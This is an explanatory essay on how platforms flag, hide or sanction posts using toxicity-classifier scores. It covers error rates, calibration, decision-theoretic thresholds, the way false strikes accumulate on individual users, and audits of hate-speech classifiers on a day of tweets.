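# Flagging, hiding and warning users on the basis of predicted toxicity: error costs, fairness and due process

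## How platforms act on a toxicity score

Websites that let the public comment often receive more comments than their staff can read. Many of them, from newspaper comment sections to the largest social networks, therefore score each comment with a machine-learning model trained on examples labelled by people. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the comment looks more like the ones people labelled as abusive. If the score is above a threshold the site has chosen, the site may alert a moderator, hide the comment from other readers, or stop the author from posting for a day. Some predictions are wrong, so some of the affected authors have broken no rule.

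The property these models detect is usually called toxicity. The best-known definition comes from Perspective, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive people out of the conversation. This is broader than hate speech, which attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexual orientation. For example, calling a referee a blind fool is toxic under this definition but is not hate speech.

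### From comment to action

Suppose a reader of a local newspaper comments under an article about a new cycle lane, "Whoever approved this is an idiot and should resign." The site's software usually sends only the text of the comment to the model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, points out that Perspective does not account for who is speaking, who the target is or what came before, and that it scores only the first 501 characters. The model returns a score, say 0.87, in about a tenth of a second.

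What happens next depends on the settings the newspaper chose. Discourse, which makes forum software, suggests in its Perspective plugin guide that sites ask authors to reconsider at about 0.85 and alert moderators at about 0.9. With those settings, the reader is asked to reconsider before her comment goes up, posts it anyway and hears no more. TSPA, a professional association for people who write and enforce platform rules, describes a system in which software removes anything above 0.99 and queues anything between 0.8 and 0.99 for a human reviewer. In that system, the same comment goes to a moderator. A stricter site might delete it at 0.8.

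A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance that the comment breaks the rule only if the model is calibrated, meaning that 87% of all the comments it scores at 0.87 break the rule. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's scores are not calibrated to any real comment section, because Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose 0.87 were exactly right in that collection, so that the odds of a toxic comment were 0.87 to 0.13, or about 6.7 to 1. On a site where only 5% of comments are toxic, multiplying those odds by 5/95 gives about 0.35 to 1, or a probability of 26%, assuming that toxic and acceptable comments on the site score like those in the collection. The score is therefore safer to use for ranking comments than as a probability.

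### Two kinds of error

The share of all posts that break the rule is called prevalence. *Technological Solutions to Online Toxicity* (Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt, 2024) cites a collection of 100,000 tweets of which about 5% were toxic. The table applies that 5% to 10,000 invented posts.

| | Platform acts | Platform leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rule | 400 | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
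| Post is acceptable | 475 (false positives) | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

A false positive is an acceptable post that the platform acts on, and a false negative is a rule-breaking post that it leaves alone. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acts on, in this example 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that it acts on, 475 of 9,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of the posts it acts on that broke the rule, 400 of 875, or 46%.

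More than half of the posts this model acts on are acceptable, even though it errs on only one acceptable post in twenty. Acceptable posts outnumber the others nineteen to one, so a small fraction of them can exceed a large fraction of the rest. Overall accuracy hides this problem almost completely. The model classifies 94% of posts correctly, while a platform that never acted would be right on 95%.

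With a higher threshold, a platform wrongly acts on fewer acceptable posts but misses more abuse. A lower threshold has the opposite effect. TSPA notes that a platform may set the threshold to keep false positives below a limit, or according to how many posts its reviewers can handle.

### What happens above the threshold

Platforms can respond to a toxicity score with anything from asking the user a question to banning them permanently. When the model wrongly flags someone, the effect on them depends largely on whether they find out and whether anyone can reverse the decision.

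The mildest action is to prompt commenters before they publish. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for newsrooms, built an early Perspective plugin that let commenters reword a comment before posting, and promised that people would always make the final decision. Instagram's prompt is more threatening, since it warns commenters that a negative comment will probably end up hidden, according to CBS News. Commenters always know when they have been prompted, and there is generally nothing to undo because they can post anyway. YouTube's prompt is easy to dismiss, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube's new feature reminds users about their mean comments* (2022).

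A flag sends a post to a human reviewer, or shows the reviewer that a model scored it as likely toxic. In triage, scores determine which posts reviewers look at first, but the reviewers decide what to do with them. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes tools that sort comments by score for this purpose, and sites that publish low-scoring comments no human has read. The Discourse guide describes a message to moderators when the plugin flags a post, but no message to the author. A moderator who disagrees with a flag can dismiss it, and the author may never know the post was flagged.

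The severity of a flag depends on whether the post is public while it awaits review. On Discourse, the post has already been published. On YouTube, channel owners can hold comments for review before publication, and PPC Land reports that flagged material stays in the spam queue for up to 60 days before it expires. If nobody reviews a comment in that time, the flag has the same effect as a deletion. Flagging can also reduce privacy, because a Discourse forum can choose to scan private messages, and moderators then receive the text of any message that scores too high.

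Hiding leaves a post up but makes it harder to see, often without the author's knowledge. When the owner of an Instagram post hides a comment by hand, the commenter still sees it and cannot tell that it has disappeared for everyone else. The owner can restore it with a tap, but the commenter has no reason to ask, so an error can last indefinitely. Instagram also hides some comments automatically behind a button that readers must press. Facebook hides comments at one classifier threshold and deletes them at another, and *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) measures the effects of this practice.

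YouTube also used to delete comments without telling the people who wrote them. In December 2022 it began notifying people when it removed their comments as abusive, at first only in English (9to5Google, 2022). On Facebook a deletion usually comes with a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards heavier penalties later. Meta says in *Restricting accounts* that it notifies people of the removal and lets them contest it, and that it restores the post and cancels the strike if it agrees that the post followed the rules. Even then, the conversation may have ended before the comment is restored. Someone who doesn't contest a wrong strike, perhaps because the first one brings only a warning, remains one strike closer to a suspension.

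Temporary suspensions vary in length. *Toxic YouTube commenters will get a 24-hour timeout* (Morris, 2022) reports that YouTube suspends users for up to 24 hours after repeated abusive comments. Under the schedule Meta gave in November 2024, Facebook limits particular features from the second strike to the sixth, then stops the user from posting or commenting for one day at the seventh strike, three days at the eighth, seven at the ninth and thirty from the tenth on. Users can see their violations on an account page. A successful appeal lifts the rest of the restriction but cannot restore the days already lost, which may be all of them if the suspension is short. TSPA describes a bug in March 2021 that led Twitter to suspend people for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis".

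The final step is a permanent ban. When banned users of Facebook or Instagram try to log in, Meta tells them about the ban and whether they can request another review, so a chance of reversal is not guaranteed. It is hard to tell from the published rules what leads to a ban. Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, warns of 30-day restrictions or removal after five strikes, whereas the older schedule reserved the 30-day restriction for the tenth strike.

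### Posts, conversations and people

The toxicity scores discussed so far rate comments that people have already written, so a reviewer who doubts a score can read the comment and apply the rule. Researchers have also built models that predict whether a conversation will turn hostile or whether a user will later break the rules. When one of these models flags a conversation or a user, the predicted behavior has not happened yet, and a reviewer may have nothing to check.

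Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026), in *Wait! There's a Way Out*, forecast whether a conversation will end in a personal attack. Their model re-estimates the probability after each comment and triggers an alert once the estimate passes a threshold. The alert must come before the attack, and the length of the conversation isn't known in advance. A false positive is a conversation that triggered an alert but stayed civil to the end. Earlier work cited in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) used such forecasts to bring in moderators before a discussion got out of control.

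Kim and colleagues tested how people handle the same task by having nine volunteers read discussions from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, one comment at a time. After each comment, a volunteer could raise the alarm or reveal the next one. Half the discussions ended in an attack. In the second round, the volunteers raised a false alarm in 15.6% of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for the best existing model. Their overall accuracy was about the same as the model's because they caught fewer of the attacks (55.6%).

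The volunteers seem to have raised fewer false alarms because they recognised which quarrels would calm down. The estimated tension fell with the very next comment after 61% of the model's alarms, but after only 24% of the volunteers'. The data suggest they weren't simply waiting for things to get worse, since the model's estimate averaged 0.61 when volunteers raised the alarm and 0.72 when the model did. The experiment involved only nine people and 84 discussions, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the gap in false alarms is wide. Half the discussions in the sample also went wrong. On a forum where far fewer do, the same false positive rate would mean that a larger share of alerts were mistaken.

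Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If a moderator steps in after an alert and no attack follows, the platform can't tell from the record whether the intervention worked or there was never any danger.

Models can also predict which users will be banned. *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2015) used 18 months of comments from the news sites CNN and Breitbart and the gaming site IGN to predict early which users moderators would later ban. With five to ten posts from a user, the model achieved an AUC above 0.80. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen future-banned user above a randomly chosen user who was never banned. Guessing gives 0.50.

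A model with an AUC of 0.80 ranks users fairly well, but its score is a poor basis for a sanction because AUC does not reflect how rare banned users are. Moderators banned only 1.7% to 3.3% of users on the three sites. Such a model might, for example, catch 70% of future-banned users while also marking 25% of everyone else. At CNN's rate of 3.3%, moderators would ban 33 of every thousand new users. The model would mark about 23 of them, along with about 242 users who would not be banned, for a precision of about 9%.

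Being banned is also an imperfect measure of offending. Cheng and colleagues found that communities grew less tolerant of these users over time and deleted more of their posts, even after allowing for the posts' quality. Users whose early posts were deleted excessively were more likely to behave badly later, so a platform that punished users early because of a prediction might help make it come true. This doesn't show that platforms ban people on such forecasts, but Meta reserves the right to disable accounts on signals such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to groups it has removed for severe violations. Those signals are a basis for inferences about a person rather than findings about anything the person wrote.

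### From word lists to written policies

The oldest automatic filter is a list of forbidden words. Such lists typically fail by blocking harmless words that contain a forbidden one. This is called the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name filters used to block because it contains an obscenity. Lists also miss insults made of ordinary words.

Perspective replaced the list with a model trained on people's ratings of comments. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women who had been targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign in video gaming. The New York Times contributed 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Jigsaw released the service in February 2017, and Campus Technology's *Google Debuts Troll-Fighting AI Tool to Moderate Online Comments* (2017) names the Times and The Economist among the first to test it. Perspective grew to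 cover 18 languages and to score insults, threats, profanity and identity attacks separately from toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

Jigsaw's model still had some of the faults of the word list. Discourse warns that an affectionate "love you man" with a swear word in the middle crosses the standard model's default threshold. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the raters' instructions let them mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a standard collection of text prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A site that kept the same threshold through an update like that would have changed its moderation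 policy without knowing it.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as its last day of service. The cut-off for new usage requests was in February. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

Evidence of where Perspective's users have gone comes from individual cases. In January, Falco (2026), in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, referred a worried forum owner to Discourse's own AI and automation features, which use a large language model, the kind of general text model behind chatbots, for triage. OpenWeb, a comment platform that once used Perspective, now describes models of its own. The model in OpenWeb's *Release Notes August 2025* (2025) gives moderators a specific reason for each rejected comment,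 and OpenWeb's *Release Notes May 2026* (2026) announced more lenient treatment of sports talk during the World Cup to reduce false positives. Meta has also begun to deploy what its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls more advanced AI systems for enforcement.

Among the replacements that Hartmann and colleagues assess, Detoxify is an open model, trained on Jigsaw's data, that applies Jigsaw's idea of toxicity in seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. With Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the site writes its rule in ordinary language and the model applies it to each comment, so a football forum can permit swearing and forbid slurs without training anything. Whoever writes the rule then decides what counts as abuse, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track changes to these prompts no better than Jigsaw tracked changes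 to its model.

Relying on an outside language model also adds false positives unrelated to the text. *Drupal AI Comment Moderation* (Joseph, 2026) examines such a set-up in Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, where saving one comment can require three calls to the model. When the AI service fails, a blocking rule that depends on its answer rejects harmless comments too.

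## Theory: what each kind of error costs and where the threshold should lie

The example thresholds so far range from 0.8 to 0.99. A sensible threshold depends on how much harm a platform prevents when it acts on an abusive post and how much it causes when it acts on an acceptable one. The platform can use decision theory to calculate a threshold from those two amounts.

### The decision rule

Suppose a moderator is deciding whether to delete the comment that calls the person behind a cycle lane an idiot. Let p be the probability that the comment breaks the site's rule. If it does, deleting it averts some harm, b. If it doesn't, deleting it does some harm, c. The moderator measures both against leaving the comment up, in any unit as long as it is the same one. Over many comments with the same p, deletion averts an average of pb and causes an average of (1 − p)c. It does more good than harm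 when

pb > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c/(b + c).

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If deleting an acceptable comment is nine times as bad as leaving an abusive one up, then c = 9b and the threshold is 9b/10b, or 0.9. If it is only a ninth as bad, the threshold is 0.1. Only the ratio matters, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how many abusive comments they would leave up to spare one acceptable comment, without having to measure either harm separately.

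A ban and a flag therefore need different thresholds. An innocent user who is permanently banned can lose years of contacts and photographs, while a mistaken flag may take up a minute of a reviewer's time. A platform might reasonably ban only above 0.9 and flag everything above 0.1. The harm averted also depends on the action. If half of abusive commenters ignore a warning, it averts only half the harm, so it has to burden everyone else correspondingly less.

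This is a simple case of the rule that Elkan (2001) derived for any two-way decision in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan recommends measuring every gain and loss from one baseline, because people easily mix baselines by mistake. For instance, a platform might count the harm of an abusive post twice, as a gain when it deletes the post and as a loss when it leaves the post up. With c = 9b, that mistake would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.82.

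The stakes can also vary from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a genuine payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, but approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum. On Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. On a platform, the size of the audience plays a similar role. If a threat will reach ten times as many people, b may be ten times as large, and a threshold of 0.9 falls to 0.47. (If deleting a widely read acceptable post also does ten times the harm, the threshold stays where it was.)

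Platforms with human reviewers can send a post to review instead of leaving it up or removing it. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives each review a fixed cost, h, and assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Leaving a post up costs pb on average, removing it costs (1 − p)c, and reviewing it costs h. In Yadav's main example, b is 5, c is 1 and h is 0.5. The policy with the lowest average cost is to leave up posts with p below 0.1, review those between 0.1 and 0.5, and remove the rest. Without reviewers, the platform would remove every post with p above 0.17.

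TSPA describes a system that removes posts scoring above 0.99 and reviews those scoring from 0.8 to 0.99. By the same arithmetic, these thresholds minimize expected loss only if a wrongful removal does 80 times as much harm as an abusive post left up, and if the burden of a single review equals 80% of the harm from that abusive post. Few platforms would endorse those values. A platform with these thresholds more likely has too few reviewers, or scores that overstate the probability of a violation.

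### Why the scores must be calibrated

The rule compares a probability with the threshold, so a platform that uses an uncalibrated score instead can do a lot of damage. Yadav compared one cheap commercial model's scores with the share of human raters who called each comment toxic. For comments the model scored at 0.97, that share was only 49% on average. Suppose a platform with c = 9b deletes such a comment because its score is above the threshold of 0.9. If 49% is the true probability, the deletion prevents an expected harm of 0.49b and causes an expected harm of 0.51 × 9b, or about 4.6b. Yadav cautions that an even split among raters may reflect a disagreement about values, in which case there is no correct answer to compare the model's score with.

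Scores can be miscalibrated when toxic comments are more or less common on a site than in the training data, as with Perspective. Elkan proved the general formula for correcting this. If Perspective's scores are accurate for its training data, half of which is toxic, a site where 5% of comments are toxic would need a threshold of 0.994 to act only on comments whose true probability of being toxic is above 0.9.

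Models can also be overconfident. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. A standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the model's odds by a number fitted to labelled examples. In Hu's test this number ranged from 2.7, which turns a score of 0.99 into 0.85, to 9.0, which turns it into 0.62. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It helps a platform place its threshold, but because it leaves the order of the posts unchanged, it doesn't make the model better at separating abusive posts from acceptable ones.

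Some models give a platform almost no useful choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a moderation model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at 0 or 1, so almost any threshold in between would give the same decisions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall.

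A platform can avoid relying on the probabilities by testing many thresholds on labelled posts and keeping the one with the lowest cost. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) compares this method with the formula. It fixes the cost of missing a bad edit at 1 and varies the cost of a false positive from 1 to 50, for which the formula gives thresholds from 0.5 to 0.98. The thresholds found by testing led to lower costs in practice. Once a false positive cost more than 30, the best threshold was 1, so the site would have done best to ignore the classifier.

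Other designers set a target for precision without weighing the harm from each kind of error. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) proposes that automated decisions should be at least as precise as human ones and, within that limit, should catch as many violations as possible. Such a target is easy to explain and check, but precision is an average over all the posts a platform acts on, so a good average can hide bad decisions near the threshold. Suppose a platform deletes 1,000 posts that each have a 99% chance of breaking the rule and 200 that each have a 50% chance. Its precision is about 91%, which would satisfy a target of 90%. But if c = 9b, the expected harm from each of those 200 deletions is nine times the expected benefit.

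### When abuse is rare

Hate speech is much rarer than toxicity in general. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, put it at 0.29% of tweets. The following illustration uses that figure, but its recall and false positive rate are invented.

Out of 1,000,000 posts, 2,900 are hateful and 997,100 are acceptable. A classifier with 80% recall flags 2,320 of the hateful posts. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,971 acceptable ones. Its precision is 2,320 out of 12,291, or about 19%. On a site where 5% of posts were hateful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 81%.

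To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the platform can make only one false positive for every nine hateful posts it catches, or about 258 in all. That is a false positive rate of about 0.026%, nearly forty times lower than before. Tonneau and colleagues collected the 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022. Even at this lower rate, a platform would wrongly flag about 97,000 of them.

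Whether 19% precision is good enough depends on what the platform does with the posts. Acting on all 12,291 prevents 2,320b of harm and causes 9,971c, so it does more good than harm only if c is less than about 0.23b. That is plausible if the platform shows the posts to a reviewer, but not if it bans their authors.

Prevalence also affects which model a site should choose. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the acceptable items and missed 54% of the harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% and missed 9%. Hu's cost formula weights each error rate by how common that kind of post is and by how much the error matters. If 5% of posts are harmful and both errors have a weight of 1, the expected cost per post is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. OLMo is then the better choice, even though Qwen was far more accurate on Hu's evenly balanced test (86% against 68%). Never acting would be better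 still, at 0.05. If a miss has a weight of 10 instead, Qwen is the better model, at 0.22 against OLMo's 0.36.

### How errors add up on one person

Even a small error rate per post can give most frequent users a false strike within a year. Someone who writes five or six posts a day writes about 2,000 a year. Suppose that each acceptable post has a 0.1% chance of earning its author a false strike, that the errors are independent, and that the author never contests a strike. About 86% of such users would then get at least one false strike in a year (1 − 0.999^2,000).

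About 5% get five or more, and at five Meta warns of a 30-day restriction or the loss of the account. Among a million users who post this much and never break a rule, that would be roughly 50,000 people. These figures are illustrative, because the error rate and the number of posts are both invented.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. When Yadav ran comments through the same model five times, each comment's score barely changed. A person whose favourite expression sets off a false positive will set it off again the next day. TSPA gives the example of Bitche, a town in France, whose name a model trained mostly on English may mistake for an insult. Someone who lives there has reason to write it often. TSPA also notes that posts about hate speech share much of its vocabulary, so members of the groups that hate speech targets may suffer more errors when they discuss it. (Whether a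 platform can equalise errors across groups is a separate problem, because different definitions of fairness can conflict.)

Clustering changes how false strikes are distributed even when the average rate stays at 0.1%. If 90% of users have a rate of 0.05% and the other 10% have a rate of 0.55%, the share of all users who get at least one false strike falls from 86% to about 67%. The share who get five or more doubles to about 10%. Almost all of them are in the higher-rate group, where more than 98% of users reach five strikes in a year. A platform that looked only at its average error rate would not detect this difference.

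Because penalties escalate, c also grows with every strike, and the threshold ought to rise with it. But a user with four genuine violations is more likely to commit another than a user with no known history, which raises p. This doesn't hold for users whose earlier strikes came from the same recurring classification error, because their fifth strike adds almost no evidence to the first.

### Costs that are easy to leave out

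In principle, the costs b and c can include any consequence of an error. In practice, it is easy to count only one reader's upset at an abusive post and one author's annoyance at a deletion, which leaves out several larger costs.

Self-censorship is the hardest to count. An author who loses a post about racism may stop writing about racism, and so may friends who hear about it. A classifier can't score posts that were never written, so these losses don't appear as false positives. Abuse also silences people. Douek (2021) points out in *Governing Online Speech* that removing harassment may increase speech overall if the people it intimidated start posting again, but treats the size of this effect as an open empirical question. Self-censorship therefore belongs in both b and c, and a platform that includes it in only one will set its threshold too high or too low.

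Suspension costs some authors much more income than others. A day's suspension only stops most people from chatting, but someone who sells through the account loses a day's sales. Because the model typically receives only the text, a platform that uses one threshold for everyone treats the two losses as equal.

One notorious mistake can damage trust more than thousands that nobody hears about. Douek's example is Facebook's removal of the "Terror of War" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Critics were still citing the removal years later. Failing to remove a post can damage trust too. In 2020, Facebook left up a militia's event page in Kenosha, Wisconsin, that called on people to bring weapons to a protest, even though users reported it 455 times.

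False positives take up time that reviewers could spend on real threats. Douek describes how Cloudflare, which provides internet services to other websites, considered this problem when it released a tool for detecting known images of child sexual abuse. Although the harm of those images is undisputed, Cloudflare worried that extra false positives would waste limited resources and overwhelm the people who deal with the reports. For hate speech, Tonneau and colleagues estimate that the reviewers' time is affordable. In their simulation, human reviewers at $20 an hour, guided by a model's scores, could prevent 80% of engagement with hateful English tweets for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue.

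A false negative mostly harms the people the abuse targets. Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate speech to worse mental health and to attacks on refugees in Germany. Measuring the harm of each post separately probably understates the total when many people abuse one person at once, since the hundredth insult in an afternoon may hurt far more than the first. The threshold for the same insult, with the same score, can therefore depend on what else the target has received that day.

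### Who decides what the errors cost

Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant". People disagree partly about whether the judgment is possible at all, because the harms differ in kind. Douek quotes the American judge Antonin Scalia, who compared weighing such interests to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Some people also object in principle to trading one person's speech against other people's safety. American constitutional law comes close to this view, since courts have largely refused to tolerate false positives in speech cases. In the formula, tolerating no false positives amounts to making c so large that the threshold approaches 1 and the platform never acts on a prediction.

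It is also unclear who should do the weighing. Platforms have a commercial stake in the result, no public mandate and, in Douek's view, no particular competence to judge public health or morals for users around the world. Governments have a public mandate, but they can't make decisions quickly enough to keep up with the volume of online speech, and their involvement in the details of what people may say is itself suspect.

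Douek replies that every system that handles speech at scale makes mistakes, so its designers cannot avoid choosing which kind to make more often. When the pandemic sent moderators home in 2020, Facebook, Twitter and YouTube relied more on software and warned that it would make more mistakes. Using less software and leaving more abuse and misinformation up would also have been a choice about errors. Any threshold fixes the ratio of c to b, even if nobody has thought about it. A threshold of 0.5, the usual default in machine learning, treats the two errors as equally bad. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label comments, uses 0.6 for Detoxify because an earlier study had used 0.6 for a different model, Perspective. Anyone who deleted comments at that threshold would be treating a wrongful deletion as one and a half times as bad as a miss.

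The cost ratio implied by a threshold is only as accurate as the calibration of the scores. On a site where 5% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 32%, so Discourse's suggested alert threshold of 0.9 implies that a needless alert is about half as bad as a missed toxic comment. That is much more reasonable than the ratio we would get by reading the score as a probability, which would make a needless alert nine times as bad, an absurd result.

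I find no way around Douek's point that somebody always chooses, but it doesn't follow that platforms are entitled to make the choice alone.

 

One option is to let each community set its own threshold. Cloudflare let its customers set the thresholds for matching images. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a model that scores text from 0 to 100 and offers cut-offs of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement. Letting the community choose suits a forum whose members know the moderators and can leave. On a large social network, the company sets the threshold, and neither the author of a post nor its target has a say.

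Legislators can change the ratio by fining platforms. CEPA, a think tank, notes that fines can reach 6% of global annual turnover under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union law that sets duties for online platforms, and 10% under Britain's Online Safety Act. It warns that platforms could rationally respond by deleting posts out of caution. A fine for abuse left up raises b for the company without changing the harm to anyone else. If it tripled b, a threshold of 0.9 would fall to 0.75. Tonneau and colleagues consider the same incentive useful, because 80% of the hateful tweets in their audit were still online after five months.

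eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's mistaken removals fell by half after it relaxed its policies in January 2025, and that total removals fell by as much as 50%. If both halved, precision stayed the same, and Meta made fewer mistakes only because it removed less. Meta said the amount of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas, but it had changed its rules as well as its enforcement, so some posts that once counted as violations no longer did.

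Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that regulators should bring these choices into the open by focusing on the decisions companies make when they design a system, before any individual case arises. Setting a published target for errors would be one such decision. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, call this target an error budget in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. A platform that aims for 97% precision accepts that up to 3% of its removals will be wrong. The three point out that the DSA makes platforms publish an indicator of their accuracy but doesn't define accuracy or require a target in advance. A platform can therefore report 95% precision without having said whether it was aiming for 90% or 99%.

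## Tests on labelled posts: how often classifiers are wrong

The examples so far used invented figures for recall and the false positive rate. To measure real ones, researchers collect posts, ask people which of them break a rule, run a classifier on the same posts and count the disagreements. The results depend heavily on how researchers collect the posts. Many research collections start from a search for abusive words, so they contain far more abuse than a real platform does, and a classifier that does well on them can still do badly on ordinary posts.

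### One day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling from all public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. For each of eight languages, they drew 30,000 tweets at random, plus 15,000 more using a method that favoured tweets with many early likes, replies and shares. They did the same for four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya), for a total of 540,000 tweets.

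Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. The definitions followed Twitter's hate policy at the time. Offensive tweets, which the policy allowed, were abusive or profane but didn't attack people for a protected characteristic. To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers planted four known positives in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the batch back if an annotator missed them.

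On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Only 0.025% of tweets were both hateful and violent. Even so, users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages that day, and someone who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would have seen one roughly every two days.

The researchers tested up to five widely used open models per language, Perspective's score for attacks on identity, and GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in November 2025. Each threshold on a model's score gives a pair of values for precision and recall, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds produces a precision-recall curve. A good classifier's curve passes close to the point where both are 100%. The area under the curve, known as average precision, summarises it as a number between 0 and 1. A model that scored tweets at random would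 have an average precision about equal to the prevalence, or 0.002 for English. Perspective had the highest average precision in all eight languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Perspective's average precision |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.60% | 0.31 |
| Turkish | 0.50% | 0.02 |
| Spanish | 0.32% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 0.25% | 0.08 |
| German | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| English | 0.19% | 0.11 |
| Indonesian | 0.12% | 0.08 |
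| Portuguese | 0.11% | 0.21 |

For English, the score of 0.11 is more than fifty times better than chance but far too low for automatic removal. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already studied 240,000 tweets from the same day, using a broader definition of hate that also counts attacks on people for their politics. They found no language or country in which the best model's precision and recall were both above 50%. The figures for single languages are rough because hate is rare. A random sample of 30,000 English tweets included only 58 hateful ones.

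GPT-5.1 returned a yes or a no for each tweet, so it appears on the graph as a single point instead of a curve. Its prompt defined hate speech, listed typical forms and told it not to flag tweets that were merely offensive, political or profane. Despite these instructions, it flagged a great many tweets that weren't hateful (very low precision) while catching most of those that were (high recall).

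### Where the false positives come from

Tweets that are offensive but not hateful are the largest group of false positives, making up 38% of the tweets in the top 0.5% of scores, on average across languages. Insults and hate speech share much of their vocabulary, and in *HateDay* offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language or country.

Models also flagged people who quoted hate in order to discuss it. One example in *HateDay* is a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". In other cases, the post was only a few letters away from hate speech. "Emigration is a catastrophy" would be an attack on immigrants if the first word were "immigration". Replies were hard to classify because the model is given only the reply. Even a human reader couldn't tell whether "Illegal migrants, they say it themselves" is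 hateful without seeing the tweet it answers.

Whether the offensive tweets count as errors depends on the site's rule. The audit's precision figures are too low for a site that bans toxicity in general, because such a site would want to catch tweets like "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", which the annotators labelled offensive. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a model on 4,000 comments from news sites, of which 7.9% were toxic. The model flagged 314 comments, of which 196 were toxic, so its precision was 62% even though its overall accuracy was 94%. It missed another 120 toxic comments. These results are much better than those for hate speech, but more than a third of the flagged comments were acceptable.

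### Poor classifiers that rank well

About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. If 2,900 of a million tweets are hateful, the top 3.2% is 32,000 tweets, of which about 1,450 are hateful. A platform that deleted all 32,000 would be making a mistake in about 95% of cases. But a reviewer who read them would find nearly sixteen times as many hateful tweets as one who read 32,000 picked at random, which would include only about 93.

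Even when a classifier ranks tweets for human review, catching most of the hate takes a lot of reading. According to *HateDay* by Tonneau and colleagues, reviewing the top-scored 1% of a day's tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages. To catch more than 80%, people would have to read at least a tenth of all tweets, or about 5.1 million a day in English alone.

In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a cheaper method, in which reviewers start with tweets that are likely to be hateful and already attracting attention. Two-thirds of hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares after ten minutes, while 11% drew 80% of all likes, replies and shares on hateful tweets. A platform can therefore prevent most of the exposure to hateful tweets without finding most of them. In the simulation, three reviewers read each tweet, and each reviewer reads 100 tweets an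 hour.

Given the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023 and the share of their decisions that concerned hate speech, review would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets on average in the six languages with staffing figures. In Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese it would have prevented almost none. Preventing 80% of exposure across all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. Using one reviewer per tweet would cut that to a third. Surfacing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of that revenue. For German alone, preventing 80% of exposure would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine of €50 million under the German law then in force.

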